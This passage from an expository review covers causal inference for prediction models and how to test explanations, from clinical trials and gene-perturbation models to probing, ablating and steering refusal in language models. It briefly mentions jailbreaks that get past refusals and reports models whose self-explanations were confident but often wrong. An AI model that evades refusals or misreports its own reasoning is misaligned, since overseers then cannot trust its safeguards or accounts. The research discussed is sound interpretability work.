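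Data from models in use are hard to interpret for the same reason. Wong and colleagues (2021) evaluated a sepsis model that many US hospitals had adopted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that low accuracy in such evaluations can mean either that a model transfers badly or that doctors acted on its warnings and prevented the outcome. Accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervening to test whether predictions are changing outcomes. It also cites earlier findings that routine updating can make a model worse when its predictions change outcomes.

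### Predicting under a stated treatment policy

One remedy is to state the treatment in the prediction. Instead of P(death | x), the model estimates P(death | x, do(treatment = t)) for each available treatment t. In the pneumonia example, an asthma patient would get two figures, 5% with intensive care and 20% without it, and a doctor could see that the bed is worth 15 percentage points. The risk under any proposed policy π, which gives treatment t to patients like x with probability π(t | x), is then

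Σ π(t | x) × P(death | x, do(treatment = t)).

An explanation of such a model can be useful advice, because it says which care the prediction assumes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that these methods need either large randomised trials with detailed information about each patient, or ordinary records that include every confounder. Cooper and colleagues had already planned to predict outcomes separately for hospital and home treatment, using records from both. But doctors send the healthier patients home, so the analyst has to adjust for everything that influenced the choice. Adjustment is impossible for a group that always gets the same treatment. If no asthma patient in the records went without intensive care, the 20% would have to come from other hospitals, medical knowledge or an experiment, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to send severely ill patients home at random.

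Such predictions are also harder to check, because a model can be highly accurate on records made under the old policy and still be wrong about the outcome of another treatment.

### Testing the decision rule

The other remedy is to test the use of the model. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed giving randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same design, a *cluster-randomised trial*. It needs no causal diagram, measures deaths instead of accuracy, and accounts for what doctors do with a prediction, including ignoring it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other policies and the general death rate may change in the same period.

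With the invented pneumonia figures, the rule raises the overall death rate from 9.5% to 11%. A trial would need about 6,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the 5% significance level, and more because researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients. Among asthma patients alone, the rate rises from 5% to 20%, so about 75 per group would be enough before allowing for clustering. Although a readable model's explanation is a poor guide to treatment here, researchers can use the odd asthma rule to identify which patients to analyse separately, or to protect before the trial begins.

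The result applies only to the model and rule the clinicians used. A hospital that refits the model or moves the cut-off has a new policy, and repeating the trial after every update would rarely be practical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave open how to plan for safe updates in advance. They note that US and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which in the radiotherapy example improved as more patients died.

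## Matching a model perturbation to a real intervention, and testing the prediction

Researchers can measure deaths in a trial of a decision rule without defining what a change in one input would mean. Testing the predicted effect of an input is harder, because changing a number in a table does not specify which real intervention to test. For example, an analyst can change a patient's recorded body-mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) from 30 to 28 and read off the new prediction. But a real patient's BMI can fall from 30 to 28 through dieting, surgery or illness, which have different effects on health.

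Illness is a confounder because it lowers weight and also raises the risk of death in other ways. An analyst can adjust for it if the records contain it. Adjustment does not help with diet and surgery, which are both deliberate ways to lower BMI. Suppose dieting from 30 to 28 lowers a person's ten-year risk of death by 2 percentage points, while liposuction leaves it unchanged. If 80% of the people who lost this much weight dieted and 20% had liposuction, their risk fell by 1.6 points on average. This figure is wrong for both groups, and it would drop to 1 point if half of the people had liposuction.

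*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports that Hernán and Taubman concluded from this problem that the effect of BMI itself is ill defined. In their view, a causal claim must concern a specific way of lowering BMI. The paper objects that epidemiologists could then no longer treat obesity or high blood pressure as causes, although doing so has served them well. *Educational note*, a paper on types of causes, adds that a study of BMI would use the same kind of measurements, follow-up and adjustment for confounders as a study of exercise. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al.*, ask what makes any intervention well defined.

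These objections show that researchers can study BMI as a cause, and that the ambiguity is a matter of degree, since "exercise" also covers both swimming and weightlifting. But a doctor using the result still needs to know whether the available treatment works like the mixture in the data.

The mixture can even hide effects in opposite directions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an invented example with total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. LDL and HDL are independent with variance 1, and a heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. The best predictor of the score from total cholesterol has slope (2 − 1)/2 = ½. Raising total cholesterol by one through LDL raises the score by 2, while raising it by one through HDL lowers the score by 1. The prediction of ½ is correct only if half of the increase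 comes from each.

### When no experiment could refute the model

Jørgensen and colleagues use an invented dialogue to show how an experiment can fail to settle whether a causal model is right. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. He knows that nothing confounds them but not which one causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

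In Omar's first attempt, B varies instead of staying at 5, so Sofia asks him to try again. He then gets B to be exactly 5, but A is always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. On his third attempt, B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says her prediction was right.

Sofia counted an action as "setting B to 5" only if A kept its usual distribution, which is what she had predicted. Her prediction would therefore have come true even if B caused A. Someone who believed that B causes A could have protected that model in the same way. The model predicts that A will average 2.5 when B is 5. Since A averaged 0 in Omar's third attempt, its defender could have rejected the attempt by claiming that Omar must have interfered with A.

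Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise by separating actions in the world from interventions in a model. They call a rule that connects the two an *interpretation*. Sofia's interpretation is circular, because it counts an action as an intervention exactly when the action produces the data that the model predicts for that intervention. They prove that under this interpretation, every causal model that fits the ordinary records also passes every experiment. No experiment could then distinguish the three worlds with the same data described earlier.

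It is surprisingly hard to avoid this circle. Four requirements for an interpretation all seem reasonable:

- If an action produces exactly the data that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different data.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the analyst is considering.
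- An action does not count as an intervention if it creates a dependence between variables that the causal diagram rules out.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any interpretation that meets all four is circular for every action that changes the data. Suppose an action counts as setting B to 5. It creates no forbidden dependence, so the analyst can construct an intervention, if necessary on all the variables at once, for which the model predicts exactly the data that the action produced. The action must count as this intervention too. It still counts as setting B to 5, because adding an intervention to the list doesn't change what the action already counted as. But an action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions, so the model must have predicted the same data for setting B to 5, and that prediction was bound to be correct.

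### Ways out of the circle

To avoid this problem, we have to give up at least one of the requirements. One alternative is to count any action that gives a variable the intended values as an intervention on that variable, even if other things change too. In the cholesterol example, a drug that raises LDL by one then counts as an intervention that raises total cholesterol by one. The model predicts that the heart disease score will rise by ½, but it rises by 2, so the experiment refutes the model. Under Sofia's interpretation, a defender of the model could reject this refutation by saying that the drug had also intervened on heart disease.

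Another alternative is to accept only *perfect* interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. A variable that still depends on its causes after an action then counts as untouched. This rule also refutes the cholesterol model.

Both rules make it possible to refute a model, but they can also reject a correct one when the experiment is clumsy. In the dialogue, Jørgensen and colleagues assume that Sofia is right about A and B. Under the rule that ignores other changes, Omar's second attempt counts as setting B to 5. A should then have kept its usual distribution, but it was always 1, so the rule rejects her model. The rule about perfect interventions treats that attempt as an intervention on both variables and does not reject the model. But it does reject the model because of Omar's first attempt, in which A had mean 2 and variance 4 and B still depended on A. The rule counts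 this as an intervention on A alone, for which Sofia's model predicts that B has mean 2 and variance 5. B actually had mean 0 and variance 7.

Under a third proposal, only the simplest action that achieves the intended change counts. If researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes in a week, and some participants start exercising hard to protect their hearts, smoking plus exercise does not count because it is not the simplest way to take up smoking. But "simplest" is hard to define. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the three on the left bring a reward, so a model predicts that going left brings a reward two times out of three. If the simplest way to go left is to pick any of the three positions at random, the model is right. If it is to take the fewest steps, the person always ends up at the one position on the left without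 a reward, and the model is wrong.

Since no general rule works in every case, something outside the model has to determine what counts as an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that experimental protocols, background knowledge and scientific conventions usually do this unnoticed. A protocol that specifies a drug, a dose and a group of patients describes the action without mentioning the predicted outcome, so researchers who follow it cannot claim they did something else if the prediction fails. Conventions are less reliable when people don't share them or, as Jørgensen and colleagues note, when a language model proposes experiments for a human scientist to run. Artificial neural networks are an unusually easy case, because researchers know their structure and can set their internal values directly.

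A model that passes one experiment can still fail another. In another example by Jørgensen and colleagues, A causes B, and two experiments that each change one of the variables are enough to identify the model. In the first, raising the average of A from 0 to 1 raises the average of B to ½, as the model predicts. A third action also raises the average of A to 1, but B then averages 1. If this action also counts as an intervention on A, the model is wrong about it, although it was right about both original experiments.

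### Predictions compared with experiments

Economists and marketing researchers have often compared effects estimated from ordinary records with the results of randomised experiments. The best-known comparison, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986), uses the National Supported Work Demonstration, a US programme that gave temporary jobs in the 1970s to randomly chosen applicants who had trouble finding work. In 1978, men in the programme earned $886 more on average than men in the control group.

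LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have to do. The men in the programme earned $15,578 less than the men in one of these groups, and adjusting for age, education and other characteristics reduced the gap only to about $8,000. Other methods and comparison groups came closer, but the usual statistical checks did not reliably identify which estimates to trust. Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, later came close to the experimental result by matching men who were about equally likely to have joined the programme. Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that this success depended heavily on which men and which variables the analysis included. The experimental result was already known by then, so a researcher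 could keep adjusting a method until it agreed.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) tested whether such failures persist with large samples and detailed information about each person. It used 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook, which had more than 5,000 facts about each user. For each experiment, it compared the measured increase in an outcome with two estimates that did not use the randomised control group. One used double machine learning, and the other matched people who were about equally likely to see the advertisement. The table gives the median increase.

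| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, but its median estimate was still almost five times too high for late steps. Judging by these medians alone, a forecast that advertising has no effect would have been closer to the truth in all three rows. Facebook shows ads to people who seem likely to respond, and even thousands of recorded facts did not fully account for this selection. The result does not carry over to every use of ordinary records, because few other systems choose whom to treat so deliberately by expected response.

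### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Biologists can specify an intervention precisely and repeat it many times. For example, they can switch a chosen gene on or off in a cell and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, partly to predict the results of such experiments.

*Deep-Learning-Based Gene Perturbation Effect Prediction Does Not Yet Outperform Simple Linear Baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compares seven deep-learning models with simple baselines. In one dataset, experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. Every deep-learning model had a larger error than a baseline that, for each pair, added the measured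 effects of increasing each gene's activity alone.

The sum assumes that the two genes do not interact, and interactions are a main reason to want a more complicated model. But the deep-learning models were no better at finding interactions than a baseline that predicted no change. When the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that had not been changed in the training data, none consistently beat a simple linear model or the average effect of changing other genes. Without these baselines, the models might have looked successful, because the activity of most genes hardly changes, so even a poor prediction correlates well with the measurements.

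Later results are more favourable. The Arc Institute trained State, a model it released in 2025, on data from more than 100 million perturbed cells. *Predicting Cellular Responses to Perturbation Across Diverse Contexts with State* (Adduri et al., 2025) reports that, on large datasets, the model distinguished the effects of different perturbations more than 30% better than earlier approaches. Its main task was to predict the effect of a known perturbation in a new kind of cell, which is different from predicting the effect of perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed before.

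Whether a model beats a baseline can also depend on the error measure. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) argues that common measures barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one, and that deep-learning models beat uninformative baselines on better-calibrated measures. Beating an uninformative baseline is an easier test than beating the sum of two measured effects, but the dispute shows that researchers should choose both the error measure and the baseline before they see the results.

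### A network trained on simulated interventions

All these methods need either causal assumptions about the system or experiments on it. FADO, the method of Flaxman and colleagues, is designed to learn from simulated experiments instead. It takes a table of ordinary records and estimates the real effect, in standard deviations of the outcome, of moving each feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

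Each step of the training works as follows:

1. A program invents several causal systems, drawn from 11 families. Some are linear and others are not, and some have hidden confounders.
2. It generates a table of ordinary records from each system, without interventions.
3. It calculates the true effect of intervening on each feature, which is possible because it knows the equations.
4. The network, which sees only the tables, estimates these effects, and the training algorithm adjusts it to reduce the squared error.

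The network was trained on 1.2 million tables, over 150,000 steps with eight systems each. It can then estimate the effects for a new table in a fraction of a second, without needing a causal diagram as input.

This does not overcome the limits of ordinary records. Suppose X and Y are Gaussian with correlation 0.6. If X causes Y, the effect of X on FADO's scale is 1.2. If Y causes X, the effect is 0, but the records look the same. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the best a network trained this way can do is output the average effect across the simulated systems that fit the table, weighted by how common each was in training. If both directions were equally common among the matching systems, it would output 0.6, which is wrong in both cases. If X were the cause in 90% of them, it would output 1.08. The answer depends on the simulator author's choices, and more records would not correct it.

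In other systems, the data contain clues about causal direction. For example, if effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the shape of the distributions can reveal which variable is the cause. LiNGAM infers a causal diagram by assuming linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden confounders. Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on 500 new simulated systems of each kind. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects for systems with five features.

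| Simulated system | FADO | LiNGAM | Simple correlation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

FADO did best except where LiNGAM's assumptions held. But it had been trained on systems from the same families as the test systems, an advantage the other methods lacked. SHAP also has a different purpose, which is to explain the model's prediction. FADO's accuracy fell on larger tables. When the number of causes per variable grew with the size of the table, a version of FADO trained on up to 64 features reached a correlation of 0.82 with 15 features but only 0.36 with 64.

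Tests on real systems were less encouraging. In one, an online shop had randomly sent some customers an advertising e-mail and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added columns that could not affect visits: a copy of the outcome with noise, a column correlated with the e-mail, and three columns of pure noise. A successful method would match the experiment's result for the e-mail and estimate effects of about zero for the added columns. The experiment measured an effect of +0.22 for the e-mail, but FADO estimated −0.01. Of the added columns, only those of pure noise got estimates close to zero, while the copy of the outcome got +1.03 and the column correlated with the e-mail got +0.16. FADO had easily identified variables caused by the outcome in small simulated systems, but that success did not carry over to these records.

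Another test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which researchers can set coloured lights and measure the results. The outcome was a light sensor's reading.

| Feature | Measured effect | FADO | Adjustment using the known diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Green light | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Blue light | 1.70 | 0.66 | 1.58 |
| Infrared sensor | 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

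FADO gave its largest estimate to an infrared sensor that only registers the light and has no effect on the outcome. It ranked the three colours correctly but greatly underestimated their effects. Adjusting for confounders using the device's known causal diagram gave much more accurate estimates for all four features. When Flaxman and colleagues resampled the records, FADO's estimate for the infrared sensor varied enough to indicate that it was uncertain. This variation is useful for finding doubtful estimates, but not for calculating a margin of error. In simulated linear systems with Gaussian noise, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so for only 25% of the real causes.

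The most favourable result on real data comes from 124 randomised trials, in which FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. CausalPFN, a similar network designed for a single known treatment, reached 0.96. However, FADO was given the tr

records themselves, and because treatment was random, the measured effect is simply the difference between the two groups' average outcomes in those records. The test shows that FADO can often recover an effect that is easy to calculate from the data, but not that it can replace a trial.

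Flaxman and colleagues present FADO as a way to rank features and separate causes from non-causes, but say that it does not accurately estimate effect sizes. Even a perfect version would not solve the problem of BMI, because an estimate for a real data table does not specify whether the patient should diet or have surgery. A simulator avoids this ambiguity because an intervention on BMI replaces one equation.

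### What a good test needs

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that lowering BMI by two points would lower systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg, and the hospital wants to know whether to believe it. A good test needs four things:

- **A named intervention.** "Lower BMI by two points" is not enough. The hospital might choose a particular six-month diet programme for patients with a BMI above 30.
- **A prediction recorded beforehand.** The hospital runs the model on the participants' records with the lower BMI, averages the change in the prediction, and writes it down. It also states whether other inputs, such as waist measurement, stay fixed or change with BMI.
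- **A measured outcome.** The hospital randomly assigns patients to the programme or to usual care, then measures their actual blood pressure. Running the model on their new records would only show that the prediction had changed.
- **A simple baseline.** One baseline is no change. A more demanding one is the average effect in earlier trials of similar diets, say 3 mmHg.

The baseline affects how large the trial must be. If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, about 63 patients per group are enough for an 80% chance of distinguishing an effect of 6 mmHg from no effect at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 6 from 3 takes about 250 per group. The smaller trial could easily show that the diet works without showing whether the model adds anything to what doctors already know.

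The hospital should also decide in advance which results would mean that the experiment failed, rather than the prediction. If the participants' BMI falls by only half a point, the trial has not tested the prediction for two points. If BMI falls by two points and blood pressure by only 3 mmHg, somebody may object that the programme also changed how much salt people ate. That may be true, but unless the protocol listed a change in salt intake as a reason to discard the result, the objection is the same excuse that Sofia used. The hospital could still conclude that the model is wrong about this diet programme, which is what it needed to know before offering the programme to patients.

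## Neural networks as the system being perturbed

Testing how a neural network responds to a change takes seconds, while a comparable trial of a diet programme takes months and hundreds of patients. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can intervene on a network at any point, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly. Researchers can also run the same input with and without the change, whereas a doctor never sees how the same patient would have fared both on and off the diet. Anyone with access to a network can therefore check directly whether an explanation predicts the network's response to a change.

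A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer turns them into long lists of numbers called *activations*. From the last activations, the model calculates a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. Researchers can read and overwrite all these numbers, but it is harder to say what an edit has changed, because nobody decided in advance what any of the numbers stands for. An explanation such as "the model refused because it recognised the request as harmful" does not specify which numbers to edit, much as "lower BMI" does not specify a treatment.

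### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's three levels to a language model that refuses harmful requests. Some users get around these refusals with specially written prompts called jailbreaks.

| Level | What researchers do | What this supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predict refusals from one layer's activations | The activations contain enough information to predict refusal | The model represents or computes refusal in this layer |
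| Intervention | Replace the activations with chosen values and count refusals | This edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, look for an edit that would have produced a refusal | The edit would have worked on this prompt | The edit would work on other prompts |

Evidence of association usually comes from a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. Suppose an early layer computes a score for how harmful a request is, and the model refuses if the score is high. A later layer stores a copy of the score that nothing else uses. A probe can predict refusals perfectly from the copy, but overwriting the copy doesn't affect whether the model refuses. The original score is a confounder, because it determines both the copy and the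 refusal.

Two common interventions are *ablation*, which removes a component, often by setting its activations to zero, and *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activations with those from another run. Either can show that a component affects refusal, but calling it "the refusal mechanism" also implies that the model can't refuse without it. Suppose a model refuses whenever component A or component B is active. A harmless prompt activates neither, and switching on A produces a refusal. A harmful prompt activates both, and removing A changes nothing because B is enough. A researcher who ran only the first experiment might call A the mechanism, and one who ran only the second might conclude that A plays no part. Joshi and colleagues therefore support testing in both directions. In this example, researchers would also have to remove A and B together, because removing them one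 at a time suggests that neither matters.

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about networks are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a fully specified edit, because researchers can make the edit, rerun the prompt and check the answer. Claims made in ordinary language are harder to verify. To test whether the model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as harmful", researchers must decide which edit counts as recognition and what else should change with it. For example, editing layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged, although real recognition might have begun in layer 5.

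The same caution applies to *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's activations. If adding a direction makes the model refuse more often, researchers have found a way to control refusal, but they have not shown that the model uses a "refusal" variable. The direction may mix several concepts, and other directions may work equally well.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims about the internals of neural networks in 50 papers. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, for example when a paper used "encodes" to describe a probe result. The count shows how easily readers could be misled, but not how many papers are wrong. The researchers had to decide which level each verb implied, and some authors may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can predict the property.

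### Attribution scores and measured effects

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, so the name is again based on association.

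Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores identify the features that actually affect a model. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its layers. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained two probes to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 features.
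2. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. The scores explained the probes' outputs.
3. They changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's next word towards "wonderful" and away from "awful".
4. They compared the scores with the measured effects for the 116 features, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

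For the neural probe, correlations among the three attribution methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The methods agreed much less with the effects in GPT-2.

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, raw weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
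| Neural probe, simpler gradient method | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A correlation of 0.28 means that one ranking accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the 150 results was significant after correction, although samples that small can reveal only strong relationships.

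Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found causes. All three explained the same probe, so they could agree even if the probe was a bad guide to GPT-2. For the linear probe, the three methods give identical scores, which are exact Shapley values and so describe the probe correctly. A mismatch between the probe and GPT-2 must therefore be part of the answer. The probe learned which features accompany positive reviews, and GPT-2 may not use those features to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

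The results for signed effects probably understate what SHAP can do. In a linear probe, as in any linear model, a feature's SHAP score is proportional to how far the feature is from its average. Xie and Al-Moubayed took that average from 100 background sentences, then averaged the scores over 2,000 other sentences from the same collection. Positive and negative scores should therefore nearly cancel, leaving mostly sampling error, whose sign gives little information about the feature. The probe's raw weights avoid this problem and predicted the signed effects best. The shared background sentences may also explain some of the agreement between methods.

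Scores for individual sentences are a fairer test because they can't cancel out as they can in an average. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these SHAP scores with the effects of ablation in 100 sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation with the signed effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one. The correlations with the size of the effect were 0.20 and 0.08. The match was still poor, so averaging cannot fully explain the mismatch.

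They also made edits whose effect on a sentence's meaning they knew in advance. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, SHAP usually ranked the features that had changed above those that had not (an AUC of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5). When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52. They attribute this to deletions changing many features, each by too little to detect. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions, so that preference was a noisy measure.

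All these results come from one small model, one sparse autoencoder, one layer and one task. They show that attribution scores can fail this test, but not how often this happens in current models, which are far larger.

### Designing a network to meet the requirement

The developer Guide Labs tried to build a language model whose explanations would predict the effects of edits. Its August 2026 report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, sets two conditions for an attribution to be faithful. *Agreement* requires that

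|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ is the observed change in a logit after an edit, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution scores imply before anyone runs the edited network, and ξ is the largest acceptable error. *Validity* requires that training covered edits of this kind. Otherwise, the observed change may reflect how the network behaves in an unfamiliar state instead of what the edited part normally does.

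Just before the output, the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, splits the activations into contributions from named concepts such as "state elections", contributions from unnamed concepts learned in training, and a remainder. Each logit is the sum of these parts. Suppose the logit for "ballot" is 5, and "state elections" contributes 2 of this with an activation of 0.8. Halving the activation to 0.4 should lower the logit by 1, and it does, because the contribution is proportional to the activation.

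The model therefore meets the agreement condition exactly for concepts, with ξ = 0. This follows from the algebra, so it would also hold for an untrained network with the same design. The agreement requires the remainder to stay fixed. The remainder is by definition whatever the concepts leave unexplained, so if the network recalculated it after the edit, the remainder would absorb the change and the logit would still be 5. The prediction covers only the edit's immediate effect. If the edit changes the word the model outputs, everything after that word may change too.

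Agreement is less certain for input words. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in words replaced by a mask token, so masking a word is the kind of change used in training, as validity requires. But the model scores words with integrated gradients, which need not match the effect of removing one input, as the example f = x₁x₂ showed. Integrated gradients also uses blends of the word and the mask token, which did not appear in training.

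A numerical prediction can be correct even when the words that accompany it are misleading. If a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender, the attribution correctly predicts the effect of editing the concept, but the name doesn't cover everything the edit removed. The report calls this *concept leakage*. Its measurements of the finished model are more relevant to this problem than to whether predicted and actual responses agree. Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 89% of the size of the logit contributions. A language model rated how well each named concept matched the words it promotes, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. The last stage of training slightly improved both figures, but a measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, where lower is better.

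### Edits that create unfamiliar states

A network will produce an output for any activations, including combinations that no text would cause. This is the same problem as the impossible patients in partial dependence plots. Suppose two activations, a and b, are equal on every real prompt, and a model's tendency to refuse is a + 5|a − b|. The second term is zero in ordinary use, so the tendency is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. If a researcher ablates a by setting it to 0 on a prompt where both are 1, the tendency rises from 1 to 5. The experiment is accurate, but it suggests that a suppresses refusal, when in ordinary use refusal rises with a.

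Researchers can reduce this risk. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the smallest steering strength that had a clear effect without pushing a probe's predictions to extremes. They also compared each edited run with one in which the sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations without any edit, because reconstruction alone disturbs the network. Neither step guarantees that the edited state could occur in ordinary use.

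Steerling-8B shows that this happens even in a network designed for editing. After the first stage of training, Guide Labs steered the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's direction to its activations. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than asking for them in the prompt (1.07 versus 0.91), but the quality was much lower (0.97 versus 1.59). About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes both problems to training that had included no such edits.

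Guide Labs then included steering in the training and compared two short runs that differed only in this respect.

| Model | Expression of the concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Further training without steering | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Further training with steering | 1.24 | 1.14 |

Most of the improvement in expressing concepts came without steering practice, but almost all of the improvement in quality came from it. Steering practice makes the model easier to control, but it complicates the use of steering as evidence. The training rewarded the model for activating a concept whenever somebody injected its direction, and for producing words associated with that concept. A later steering experiment therefore partly measures how well the model learned this response, which may differ from the concept's role without steering.

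### From test prompts to deployment

An edit that creates only familiar states can still have a different average effect after a model is released, because the average depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose an edit raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points for plainly worded harmful requests, but by only 5 points for those disguised as fiction. If 90% of the test prompts are plainly worded, the average effect is 36.5 points. If 90% of the harmful requests in deployment are disguised, the average effect is 8.5 points, even though nothing inside the network has changed.

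Joshi and colleagues cite several studies in which a result did not carry over. After researchers edited what a model stated as fact, the change sometimes disappeared when they rephrased the question. Probes, including some built on sparse autoencoders, failed on data from a different source. In other work, a probe predicted a property accurately, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

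More test prompts help only if they distinguish between the possible explanations. If every cheerful text in a test set is about holidays and every gloomy one is about work, a direction that controls "holidays" will look like one that controls "cheerfulness". A few gloomy texts about holidays could reveal the mistake, while thousands more texts like the originals would not. The causal models that fit the same records present the same problem, except that here researchers can write the missing cases themselves.

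Some researchers prefer to avoid claims about what a network represents. Joshi and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge methods instead by their success on practical test tasks chosen to resemble the final goal. That would be enough for someone who only wants a filter that works on the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task tells us about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test but fail elsewhere. They accept that extensive testing partly solves this problem, and they have not yet shown that their own framework can predict failures.

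### Asking the model to explain itself

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and checking these explanations does not require access to the model's activations. Suppose a model answers that a dessert is unsuitable for vegetarians "because it contains gelatine". This suggests that the answer would change if the recipe used agar, a seaweed-based substitute, and anyone can test this by asking the model about the altered recipe.

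The usual test measures *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation helps somebody predict a model's answers to altered questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version. The predictor, a person or another language model, first sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then sees the explanation and predicts again. The explanation is scored by how much the predictions improve. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar design with both human users and language models as predictors.

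The first phase matters because a good predictor may not need the explanation. If a model answers 80% of the altered questions correctly, a predictor that always chooses the right answer will match the model 80% of the time. A score of 82% with the explanation would then be a gain of only two points. The predictor also has to anticipate the model's mistakes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a language model as the predictor and instructs it not to assume that the other model will answer correctly, even when the question looks simple.

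*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, helped five language models predict the two models' behaviour. The original models' explanations did not improve the predictions. After further training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific statements about what would have changed their behaviour, but these were often wrong.

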